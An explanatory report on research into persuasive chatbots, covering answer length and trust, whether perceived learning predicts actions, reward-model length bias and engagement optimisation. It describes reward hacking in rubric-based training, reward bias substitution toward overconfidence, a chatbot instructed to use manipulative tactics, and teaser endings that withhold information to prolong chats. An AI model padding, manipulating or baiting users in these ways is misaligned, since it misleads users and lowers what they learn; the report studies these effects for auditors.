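*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether the length of an AI's answers affects how much people trust them. In the main experiment on length, 179 Americans each saw an AI's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions came from academic and professional exams or from trivia quizzes, and the researchers chose ones that the models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, often got wrong.

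Each answer came in one of nine versions, with a statement that the AI was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one 34. Without an explanation, the text was about nine words long.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none, was over 100 for the first comparison and 25 for the second. A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence.

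The longer text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that the two don't differ. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong that the hundred-word explanations didn't convey.

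The study's design partly explains the low human scores, because the AI's answers included "I am sure" or "I am not sure" regardless of its actual confidence. With ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. In the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A short "I am not sure" that matches the model's confidence can therefore be more informative than a long explanation.

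This experiment doesn't isolate length as well as the one on environmental arguments did, because a longer explanation also gives more reasons, and people can reasonably be more confident in an answer that comes with reasons. But if the reasons had helped people evaluate the answers, confidence should have risen more for the right answers than for the wrong ones. Most participants had no expertise in the exam subjects, and they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time.

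Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence in an answer, not perceived learning. The two are probably related, since someone who thinks an answer is correct will tend to think they have learned something from it. The models they tested are also old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so confidence in them is more often justified, but that doesn't help with the answers that are still wrong. The people who rate answers during a model's training also tend to prefer long ones.

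### When longer text is harder to read

Length can reduce fluency. A long reply may suggest a strong case, but it also takes more effort to read, and readers can mistake that effort for a sign that the text is unclear or that they aren't learning. The environmental experiment avoided this problem by using long and short arguments that were equally easy to understand. Long and short chatbot replies may not be, particularly when people read them on a phone.

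Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of a reply's length adds 4 points to how informative it feels on a 100-point scale, and that every 100 words subtracts 2. Going from 100 to 200 words then raises the score by 2 points, going from 200 to 400 leaves it unchanged, and going from 400 to 800 lowers it by 4. An auditor whose logs contained only short replies would find that longer ones feel more informative, while one with only very long replies would find the opposite.

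Response length does not consistently predict even how much people feel they have learned. People felt they had learned less from the short, slow replies in the debaters' experiment, but they also felt they had learned less from the wordier system in the comparison of an essay, a chatbot and a game.

Whether a long reply seems more or less convincing probably depends on the reader's situation. Headings and short paragraphs can make a long reply easy to skim, so it benefits from both length and fluency. A dense reply should seem less convincing because it is hard to read, but according to the elaboration likelihood model, people who can't follow a message rely more on cues such as length. A voter who gives up halfway through a 400-word answer on school funding might then conclude that the candidate must have a good case, or that the chatbot is hiding a bad one.

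## Whether learning predicts opinions and actions

An auditor who could quiz every user of a persuasive chatbot and measure perfectly what they had learned might still not know whether those users had changed their minds or would do anything differently.

People can learn about an issue and keep the same opinion. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a statement, such as one in favour of school uniforms. Participants then researched it with a chatbot or a search engine and listed arguments again. Chatbot users gave 2.77 new arguments on average, yet 66% of them rated their agreement with the statement exactly as before on a seven-point scale. The results for search were almost the same (2.58 arguments and 68%), although chatbot users researched for about eight minutes and search users for only five and a half. Most participants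 didn't repeat their first list, so some of the new arguments may have been things they already knew.

### Feeling informed and signing a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on persuasive chatbots. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to get people to sign one of ten real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the welfare of pigs. Signing required participants to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling.

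The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how much new information they had learned. The researchers then compared averages across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second.

| Correlation across conditions | First experiment | Second experiment |
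|---|---|---|
| Perceived learning and change in support for the petition | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Perceived learning and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Change in support and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |

An auditor could have used users' ratings of how much they had learned to rank these chatbots well by how much they changed opinions, but the ratings would not have helped identify the chatbots that collected the most signatures.

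The study didn't test participants' knowledge, so it shows only that feeling informed is correlated with changes of opinion. Participants also reported their learning and their support in the same session, so a chatbot that made a good impression might have raised both ratings without teaching much. But a good impression alone is less likely to make someone share an email address.

Correlations based on 15 or eight averages are also imprecise. The 95% interval around −0.15 runs from about −0.61 to 0.39, and the one around 0.18 runs from about −0.60 to 0.78, so a moderate link between changing opinions and collecting signatures is still possible. The difference between 0.87 and −0.15 is much too large for chance to explain.

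One reason for the contrast may be that the chatbots affected different people in different ways. They changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but affected signing mostly among people who did. The researchers checked that the difference in opinion change wasn't just because supporters had reached the top of the opinion scale. A supporter may need only a prompt to sign, while a sceptic who has become more favourable may still be unwilling to. In the Wisconsin election, a chatbot could similarly have won votes by reminding Taylor's supporters about polling day, without teaching them anything or changing their opinions.

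### Whether the kind of information matters

In the second experiment, presenting facts and evidence about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. The best at getting signatures was a combined strategy that let the model choose from all the others (23.7 points), followed by helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2) and leading them through increasingly specific commitments (20.6).

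Similar instructions to use facts greatly increased the number of claims in earlier political experiments. The strategy with the fewest signatures would therefore probably have ranked first among the eight by claim count.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that information drives changes in attitudes but not in behaviour. That is a little too strong, because the factual strategy was still more than two-thirds as effective as the best one. But the facts may not have caused that effect, because all the persuasive chatbots were trying to get a signature and the experiment had no group in which a chatbot simply asked for one.

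Facts about what an action achieves may work better than facts about the issue. Another of the eight strategies gave people evidence of how individual actions lead to measurable results. It got more signatures than the strategy of giving facts about the issue, but fewer than the three leading strategies.

The final experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used the same approach to raise money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. The researchers told the model to share concrete facts about what donations accomplish. After the conversation, each of the 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

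The AI raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with a control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The AI persuaded more people to give, and its donors gave more each. In the first petition experiment, where the chatbots asked for signatures, donations rose by only 4.9% of the bonus. The two studies differ in many ways, but a chatbot probably has more effect on the action it asks for than on a related one.

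Concrete facts were therefore part of a successful appeal, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused its success. It didn't test any other AI strategy, so the same model might have raised as much by telling stories. The ratings also suggest that the AI did more than supply facts. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms in the questionnaire, and its biggest leads were on helping them plan (15.0 points on a 100-point scale) and building up commitments (12.6), compared with 10.3 on facts about impact.

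For beliefs, there is better evidence that the kind of information matters. In the conspiracy experiments, leaving out evidence weakened the chatbot's effect on belief, but brevity did not detectably weaken it. Costello and colleagues also found that only the chatbot's reasoning-based tactics helped to explain the change in belief.

None of these studies varied the kind and amount of information separately when measuring actions. A clean test would keep the number of claims constant and change only whether they concern the problem or what a signature would achieve. Until someone runs that test, the poor result for facts about the issue is a good reason to doubt that more claims lead to more action.

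### Knowledge, attitudes and behaviour outside chatbots

Older research that tested people's knowledge also suggests that knowledge has little effect on behaviour. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024), in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, reviewed meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They compared programmes aimed at eight individual targets, including attitudes, emotions and habits, and found that those aimed at knowledge changed behaviour least. For example, giving people information about vaccines multiplied the odds of vaccination by 1.04. If half of a group would have got vaccinated anyway, that raises the share to about 51%.

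A correlation between knowledge and behaviour can overstate how much knowledge affects behaviour. Financial knowledge correlates at 0.29 with sensible financial behaviour, but at only 0.09 when researchers measure the behaviour after the knowledge. Part of the larger correlation may arise because people learn about money by managing it. An auditor could similarly overestimate the effect of knowledge on how a chatbot's users vote, because people who already planned to vote for a candidate may also know more about that candidate.

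The review doesn't establish that every programme taught people anything, so some may have failed at that step. Albarracín and colleagues also suggest that what people learn often has little to do with the behaviour the programme targets. For example, knowing where the polling station is helps a voter more on election day than knowing a statistic about school funding.

Attitudes seem to predict behaviour better than learning does. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that changing people's attitudes changed their behaviour by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe (2021) compared results within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The relative effectiveness of the messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes,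 intentions or behaviour.

This is hard to reconcile with the petition experiments. The results may differ because some of the petition strategies, such as making a plan, aim at action without trying to change an opinion. Attitudes could then be a good proxy for action when comparing two versions of an argument, but not when comparing an argument with a plan. That can't be the whole explanation, because the first petition experiment didn't compare those strategies and found no correlation either. With only 15 conditions, it may have missed a modest correlation.

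The subject of the conversation matters too. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one option, and others read cards that favoured one. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to use manipulative tactics and gave the other only the hidden goal. The choices involved fictitious petitions, investment funds and food supplements, but participants believed their choices were real.

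| Subject | Beliefs, compared with cards | Action without payment | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Chatbots changed more | More people willing to sign a petition | No detectable difference in donations |
| Finance | Chatbots changed more | No detectable difference in requests for an adviser | More people invested their bonus |
| Health | Mixed | No detectable difference in requests for an adviser | No detectable difference in paying for a trial |

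The mixed result for health beliefs depended on the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot told to use manipulative tactics reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, while the other chatbot was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. An auditor therefore can't use a single rate to predict actions from changed beliefs, even for a single model.

### How long the changes last

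In September 2026, the team that had compared AI with debaters and canvassers asked their participants about the same political issues again. The 2,782 people who answered had held their conversations five to ten months earlier, in most cases about ten months.

| Persuasive effect | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
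| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

By the follow-up, the AI's effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size. The AI was still more persuasive than the humans, but its lead had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5. The follow-up wasn't part of the original plan, though people who had talked to the AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to humans.

The effect on opinions probably fades fastest at the start. In the earlier political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. If the effect had kept shrinking by about 60% a month, almost none would be left after ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that a follow-up after one month would detect most of the eventual loss.

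Some effects fade more slowly. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the effect remained two months later. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor corrected false beliefs better than a textbook at first, but much of that advantage was gone after two months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that an effect on moral judgements was at least as large after two weeks. That study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely significant, so it is weak evidence that the effect didn't fade.

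How much people remember when tested may matter more for how long an effect lasts than for how large it is at first. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. The experiments used texts, a game and videos to warn people about misinformation and teach them to resist it. How much people remembered best predicted how long the protection lasted, ahead of their motivation to resist.

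It is less clear whether better memory causes longer protection. In the experiment with texts, people who read the message again after about a week remembered 0.74 standard deviations more of it at the end of the month than those who read it once. Their protection was only 0.19 standard deviations greater, and that difference could be due to chance. The researchers measured protection by asking how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and the answer is close to a remembered fact. Opinions about a candidate may depend less on memory. Quiz scores might still help an auditor predict which changes of opinion will last, but someone would first have to test this with persuasive chatbots.

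An audit that measures opinions only at the end of a chat can therefore greatly overstate the lasting effect. It can also give a misleading comparison between two forms of persuasion. In the earlier political experiments, the GPT-4o conversation initially changed opinions much more than the 200-word message did, but a month later their effects were almost equal.

Measuring straight away makes more sense when the goal is a single action. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants got another £1 and could again donate some of it. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, but the charity kept the money from the first. Likewise, a campaign that texts people the day before an election needs a new opinion to last only a day.

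### Choosing what to measure

An auditor who wants to know whether users learned accurate information needs a fact-checked knowledge test. Measures of opinion change and perceived learning cannot replace it, because false claims seem to change opinions and increase perceived learning about as much as true ones do.

To find out whether a chatbot is changing people's views, the auditor should compare users' opinions with those of a control group, even if users remember none of the arguments. The auditor should repeat the survey about a month later, or close to the date when the opinion will matter, such as polling day.

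To find out whether a chatbot changes what people do, the auditor has to measure their actions. The auditor should include people who already agreed with the chatbot, because it may affect them most. In Wisconsin, turnout records could show whether the people who got the texts voted, though not for whom. The auditor would also need a comparison group of similar voters whom the campaign had randomly chosen not to text.

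## How training and evaluation reward longer answers

Chatbots write long replies partly because longer answers have tended to win the comparisons that developers train them on. In the usual training process, a person or another language model picks the better of two answers to the same question. A separate program, called a *reward model*, learns from thousands of these choices to give higher scores to answers that are likely to win. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. Most persuasive chatbots run on general-purpose language models, so they start with the habits this training produced.

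### How a small preference grows

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn two scores into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance.

Suppose answer A has 100 words and answer B has 300. On content alone they deserve scores of 2.0 and 1.7, so raters should prefer A 57% of the time. If raters also give 0.2 points for every 100 words, regardless of content, the scores become 2.2 and 2.3. Raters then prefer A about 48% of the time, and a reward model trained on these choices will score B higher.

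This length bonus is small. If two answers are equally good and one is 100 words longer, the longer one wins 55% of the time. But training can turn a slight preference into a large change, because it pushes the chatbot towards whatever raises the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for where this process ends up:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

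β controls how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behaviour, with a smaller β allowing bigger changes. If answer lengths follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the rest of the score, the average answer grows by b · s² / β words, where b is the bonus per word and s is the standard deviation of length. With b = 0.002, s = 50 and β = 0.05, an average of 200 words would grow by 100 to 300, even though raters hardly favoured length. These numbers are only an illustration, because real training often stops short of this end point and length is usually related to content.

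Lamparth and colleagues credit Singhal and others with finding in 2024 that learned scores correlated with response length and that the resulting chatbots were wordy.

The same bias affected evaluation. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, has a language model judge a chatbot's answers against those of a reference chatbot and reports how often the chatbot wins. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues added a *length-controlled* win rate. They fitted a model of the judge's choices that included the difference in length between the two answers, then calculated what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the benchmark harder to game with wordy answers and brought its rankings closer to those based on human votes.

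The correction can reverse a ranking. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PiKa*, compared three versions of the same small Llama model, with GPT-4.1-mini as one of the judges:

| Version | Average answer (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Magpie-Pro data | 2,461 | 28.5% | 20.2% |
| Trained on PiKa data | 1,927 | 27.6% | 29.0% |
| Meta's official version | 1,949 | 25.5% | 25.4% |

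The wordiest version had the highest ordinary win rate, though its lead over the second-place version could easily be chance. It ranked last once the benchmark controlled for length.

### Content or bulk

Controlling for length is the right correction if raters prefer longer answers just for being longer, but it unfairly penalizes those answers if raters prefer them for their extra content.

Hu and colleagues tried to find out whether raters prefer longer answers for their content or for their length by splitting the win rate into two parts. *Desirability* is how good an answer is regardless of its length. *Information mass* depends on length, and they measured it with conditional entropy, roughly how hard the answer's words are to predict from the question. A sentence that repeats the previous one should add little because it is easy to predict, while a new statistic adds more. According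 to Borisov and colleagues' summary, longer answers won mainly because they had more information mass, which suggests that raters were responding more to content than to length.

That is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because information mass can rise without an answer becoming more accurate. An invented statistic is at least as hard to predict as a real one, so it can raise information mass too.

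Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated the effects of content and length more directly, using language models as judges. In 50 pairs of answers, one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with elaboration but no new facts. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. The score for the padded pairs is the share in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

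| Judge | Padded pairs: preference for the longer answer | Cut pairs: chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | At least 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 96% |

All five judges could recognise a complete answer, but three also tended to prefer padded ones. Soumik concludes that Claude leaned towards concise answers, but 50 pairs are too few to show this. The margin of error could be as wide as ±0.28, so Claude and GPT-4o may have been neutral. Elaboration can also make an answer easier to follow without adding facts, so some of the preference for longer answers may have been reasonable.

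Formatting influenced the judges more than length did. When the content was identical, four of the five judges strongly favoured answers with headings, bullet points and similar formatting over plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted answer 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Tuning a chatbot with such judges could therefore make its replies longer and more heavily formatted without adding information.

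### When developers push back against length

Developers know about length bias, and some newer reward models overcorrect for it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words. The correct ones came in a concise version of about 171 words and a verbose version of about 477. The table shows how often each reward model gave the correct answer the higher score.

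| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The old model, DeBERTa, couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. It did well with verbose correct answers only because it favoured longer answers. The four newer models made more mistakes when the correct answer was long. A small language model wrote the verbose versions and may have introduced errors that deserved a lower score. But Fein and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models by removing the part of the models' internal activity that distinguished long answers from short ones, which suggests that length was the main cause.

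A reward model can score longer answers lower on one kind of question and higher on others. Skywork-Llama-8B gave verbose maths answers lower scores, but across a broad benchmark its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length. Yin and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.31 when they used the same reward model to build their training data. They used it to choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones (5,343 characters against 4,969), and the longest of the five was chosen 30.8% of the time.

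Yin and colleagues conclude that length was not the dominant factor, and these numbers support that conclusion. Some of the correlation may also reflect prompts that call for longer answers. Still, the longest of the five answers won about one and a half times as often as the 20% expected by chance. The five answers came from the same model and may not have differed much in length, which would limit how much longer the winners could be.

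A preference this mild doesn't have to produce a wordy chatbot. The version of Llama trained on the chosen answers wrote slightly shorter replies on AlpacaEval than Meta's official version did. But it only learned to imitate those answers. Training that repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its reward model score can amplify any bias in the reward model more than imitation does.

Subtracting points for length, the obvious remedy, can create a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, with a penalty for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

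| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The replies became 17% shorter, as intended, but also more confident and much less accurate. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed these problems. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

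Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when suppressing one bias leads the model to exploit another. Confidence is a likely substitute for length because hedging takes words. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Penalising length therefore removes text that added little to the reward anyway, even though it might have warned users that the answer was doubtful.

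A length penalty might also favour flattery. Across 14,375 replies to people who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other readers, the replies that sided with them were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. However, sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to fix such biases. None came with enough published evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. The fixes may have worked, but showing this requires testing the retrained chatbot's answers for other biases as well as the one the developer set out to fix.

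### Checklists that pay for inclusion

Some developers now replace the single overall preference with a checklist, or *rubric*, of things a good answer should contain. This can make answers even longer, although it sounds like a way to reward content over length.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 12,956 checklist items and found that 90.2% of the points were for including something and only 8.6% were for being correct or leaving something out. Training on medical checklists made answers much longer and increased the number of factual claims, including incorrect ones. Strong language models favoured the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts when they judged the answers using the checklist, but favoured the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged without it. They rated the trained chatbot's answers as more complete but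 less accurate, less relevant and far less concise.

Longer answers can make it harder to find the one thing a user needs to know. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an answer about a medical emergency that first advised calling 911 after 2,165 characters. Training on checklists had made answers four times as long. Their score on the checklist-style measure rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but their score on criteria that doctors wrote and the developers kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

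Cutting the chatbot's answers by 42% did not improve its score on the doctors' criteria, but changing how the checklist awarded points recovered about a third of the loss. Under the new scoring, the chatbot earned points for a group of related items only if it satisfied all of them, so it could no longer make up for missing the crucial advice by adding easy extras. The answers were long mostly because of what the training rewarded. An auditor shouldn't assume that a chatbot's replies have become more useful because they have become shorter.

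Developers can also reward answers for leaving out unnecessary or incorrect statements. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided each answer into units of about one sentence and calculated the share that were both necessary and factually correct. They combined this share with the usual checklist score, so a chatbot had to do well on both. Answers became 2.6 times shorter than with the checklist score alone but covered a similar amount of the checklist. On one set of medical questions, a judge preferred them to the untrained model's answers 68.0% of the time, up from 10.6% with the checklist score alone.

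### How much text is unnecessary

Borisov and colleagues measured padding in finished chatbots with a benchmark called YapBench. Its 304 prompts need only a very short reply. They are simple questions such as "Who wrote 1984?", one-line coding tasks and messages too vague to answer. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest sufficient reply and counted how many characters longer a chatbot's reply was. They took the median excess for each of the three kinds of prompt and averaged the medians.

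The 76 chatbots, all from 2025 or earlier, varied widely in how much excess text they wrote. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, had the least at 23 characters, while GPT-5.2 had 87. Borisov and colleagues report that newer chatbots tend slightly to write more unnecessary text, with a correlation of 0.21 across 57 models. The 95% interval for a correlation of that size is about −0.05 to 0.45, so there may be no trend.

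The excess also depended on the type of prompt. GPT-5.2 wrote 190 unnecessary characters in response to vague messages but only 21 on coding tasks. Grok 4 Fast wrote 154 on factual questions and fewer than two on coding tasks. So the average response length in a log can change when users ask different kinds of questions, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

Unnecessary text can still be informative. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, several chatbots also gave Jupiter's diameter. YapBench counts the diameter as excess, but it is a correct, fact-checkable claim that a curious user might remember.

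### Recalibrating after an update

A rule for estimating information from word count is only valid for the version of the chatbot it was based on. Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot makes one useful, accurate point for every 50 words, so a 300-word conversation contains six. An update then makes the replies 2.6 times shorter without removing any points, roughly as in the experiment by Ryu and colleagues. The same six points now take about 115 words, but the old rule would give an estimate of just over two. If an update added padding instead, the rule would overestimate the number of points.

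Ryu and colleagues compared training methods, not successive releases of a commercial product, and real updates may change the amount of content per word much less. But the auditor can't tell from the word count alone how much an update changed it. A campaign's chatbot may also change when the supplier of the underlying model releases a new version, even if the campaign changes nothing.

The auditor should therefore record which version wrote each reply and avoid pooling word counts across versions. Giving the old and new versions the same user messages would show how many accurate claims each makes per 100 words, unaffected by changes in what users ask. If a language model counts the claims, the auditor should use the same model for both versions, since models differ in how they treat padding. The auditor should also recheck the relationship between word counts and quiz scores.

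## How chatbots are made to keep conversations going

Developers can reward a chatbot for longer conversations, just as they can for longer answers. But a conversation only gets longer if the user sends another message, and people do that for very different reasons.

| Why the user writes again | A typical message | Usual effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | "How do other countries do it?" | Adds something new |
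| A real follow-up need | "Does that apply to renters?" | Adds something the user can act on |
| Confusion | "What does that mean?" | Makes up for an unclear reply |
| Repair of an error | "No, I meant the county election" | Makes up for a wrong reply |
| An answer split into pieces | "Go on" | Adds no more than one longer reply would have |
| A teaser | "OK, what is it?" | Depends on what the chatbot held back |
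| Pressure not to leave | "I really have to go" | Adds little or nothing |

An auditor often can't tell from the user's message alone why the conversation continued. A user might ask "What is it?" after a teaser or a muddled explanation, so the auditor also has to read the chatbot's previous reply.

### Two conversations with four turns

In two invented conversations, voters text a campaign's chatbot about a candidate for the school board. The first voter asks where the candidate stands on class sizes, and the chatbot answers that she wants a limit of 24 pupils. The voter asks what that would cost, and the chatbot gives an estimate of $3 million a year. When the voter asks where the money would come from, the chatbot replies that a reserve fund would cover two years and that the candidate hasn't said what happens after that. The voter then asks for the date of the election, and the chatbot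 gives the correct date.

The second voter opens with the same question. The chatbot replies that the candidate's plan will surprise most parents and offers to reveal it. "OK, what is it?" the voter writes. The chatbot says she will put children first, then hints at a detail her opponent hopes nobody will notice. When the voter asks for the detail, the chatbot says only that the opponent sees things very differently. The voter writes "I have to go", and the chatbot asks for one more minute.

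Both conversations have four turns and could easily have the same number of words. Yet the first voter could now answer four questions about the election, while the second couldn't answer any. Counting claims would distinguish the two conversations, but not if the second chatbot had padded its teasers with invented statistics.

### Selecting the replies that people answer

The clearest published case of a company optimising directly for longer conversations is Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with virtual friends and fictional characters. Its researchers described their method in a 2023 paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Their chatbot used GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards, which they had trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland.

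The researchers first labelled each of the chatbot's past replies a success if the user went on to send at least a set number of messages, such as one or two, and a failure otherwise. This gave them millions of labels without paying human raters. They then trained a reward model to predict the label from the recent conversation. At every turn, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The method doesn't require instructing the chatbot to prolong conversations, so an auditor who read only the chatbot's instructions would miss it.

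According to the paper's summary, average conversation length, measured in user messages per session, rose by up to 70%, and retention rose by more than 30%. But the largest increase in length in the detailed results is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different version of GPT-J. The researchers measured retention by following groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. They also tried a second kind of label, based on whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply.

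| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that increased turn count the most improved retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real.

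Large increases in conversation length can come from small changes in each reply. If a user answers every reply with the same probability p, the average number of turns is:

average turns = 1 / (1 − p)

At p = 0.90 the average conversation lasts 10 turns, and at p = 0.94 it lasts almost 17. A chatbot whose replies are slightly more likely to be answered can therefore have conversations that are two-thirds longer. An auditor comparing individual replies from the two versions might not notice a difference.

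Conversation length also depended on things unrelated to content. When the researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A campaign's turn count could fall on a busy evening just because its servers were slow.

The researchers measured conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and return visits, but not what anyone knew afterwards. That's reasonable for an entertainment app. But a political campaign with enough old conversations could use the same method, and it would have no way to tell from these measures if voters started to learn less.

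### The ChatGPT teasers of March 2026

In early 2026, ChatGPT users noticed that its answers often ended by promoting a follow-up. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* gives a typical example. The writer asked what a heart valve replacement is and got a complete answer. ChatGPT then offered to explain what the operation feels like, how risky it is, what the survival rates are and which famous people have had it, adding "there are quite a few". The writer had been ready to stop but spent half an hour reading about celebrities.

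Other endings withheld information more deliberately. MediaCat UK collected several that users had posted, including one that mentioned a "very specific mistake" stylists make with a certain haircut and another that offered to reveal a "life changing hack".

A teaser of this kind can raise the turn count while lowering learning. Suppose a chatbot used to give five facts in a reply, but now gives four and shares the fifth only if the user asks. If 60% of users ask, conversations become 0.6 turns longer on average, but users receive an average of 0.4 fewer facts.

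Some people suspected that the models had picked up the habit in training. In *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a researcher about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that the cause is probably the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The researcher asked several GPT-5 models without a system prompt "How can I rake my yard?", a question known to produce teasers on the ChatGPT website. No teasers appeared in 450 runs, or in 864 answers that eight models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave to more varied questions.

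None of the 450 runs of the yard question produced a teaser. If the true rate had been even 1%, the chance of that result would have been only about 1%, so the models almost never produced teasers under those conditions. The researcher also noticed that the teasers seemed to have appeared in several models at once, which fits a change to shared instructions better than separate training. This point is more speculative because it relies on when people began to complain.

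The researcher did not run the same models with ChatGPT's system prompt from that week, which would have been the most direct test. The researcher also acknowledges that the models might have acquired a tendency in training that appears only under certain instructions.

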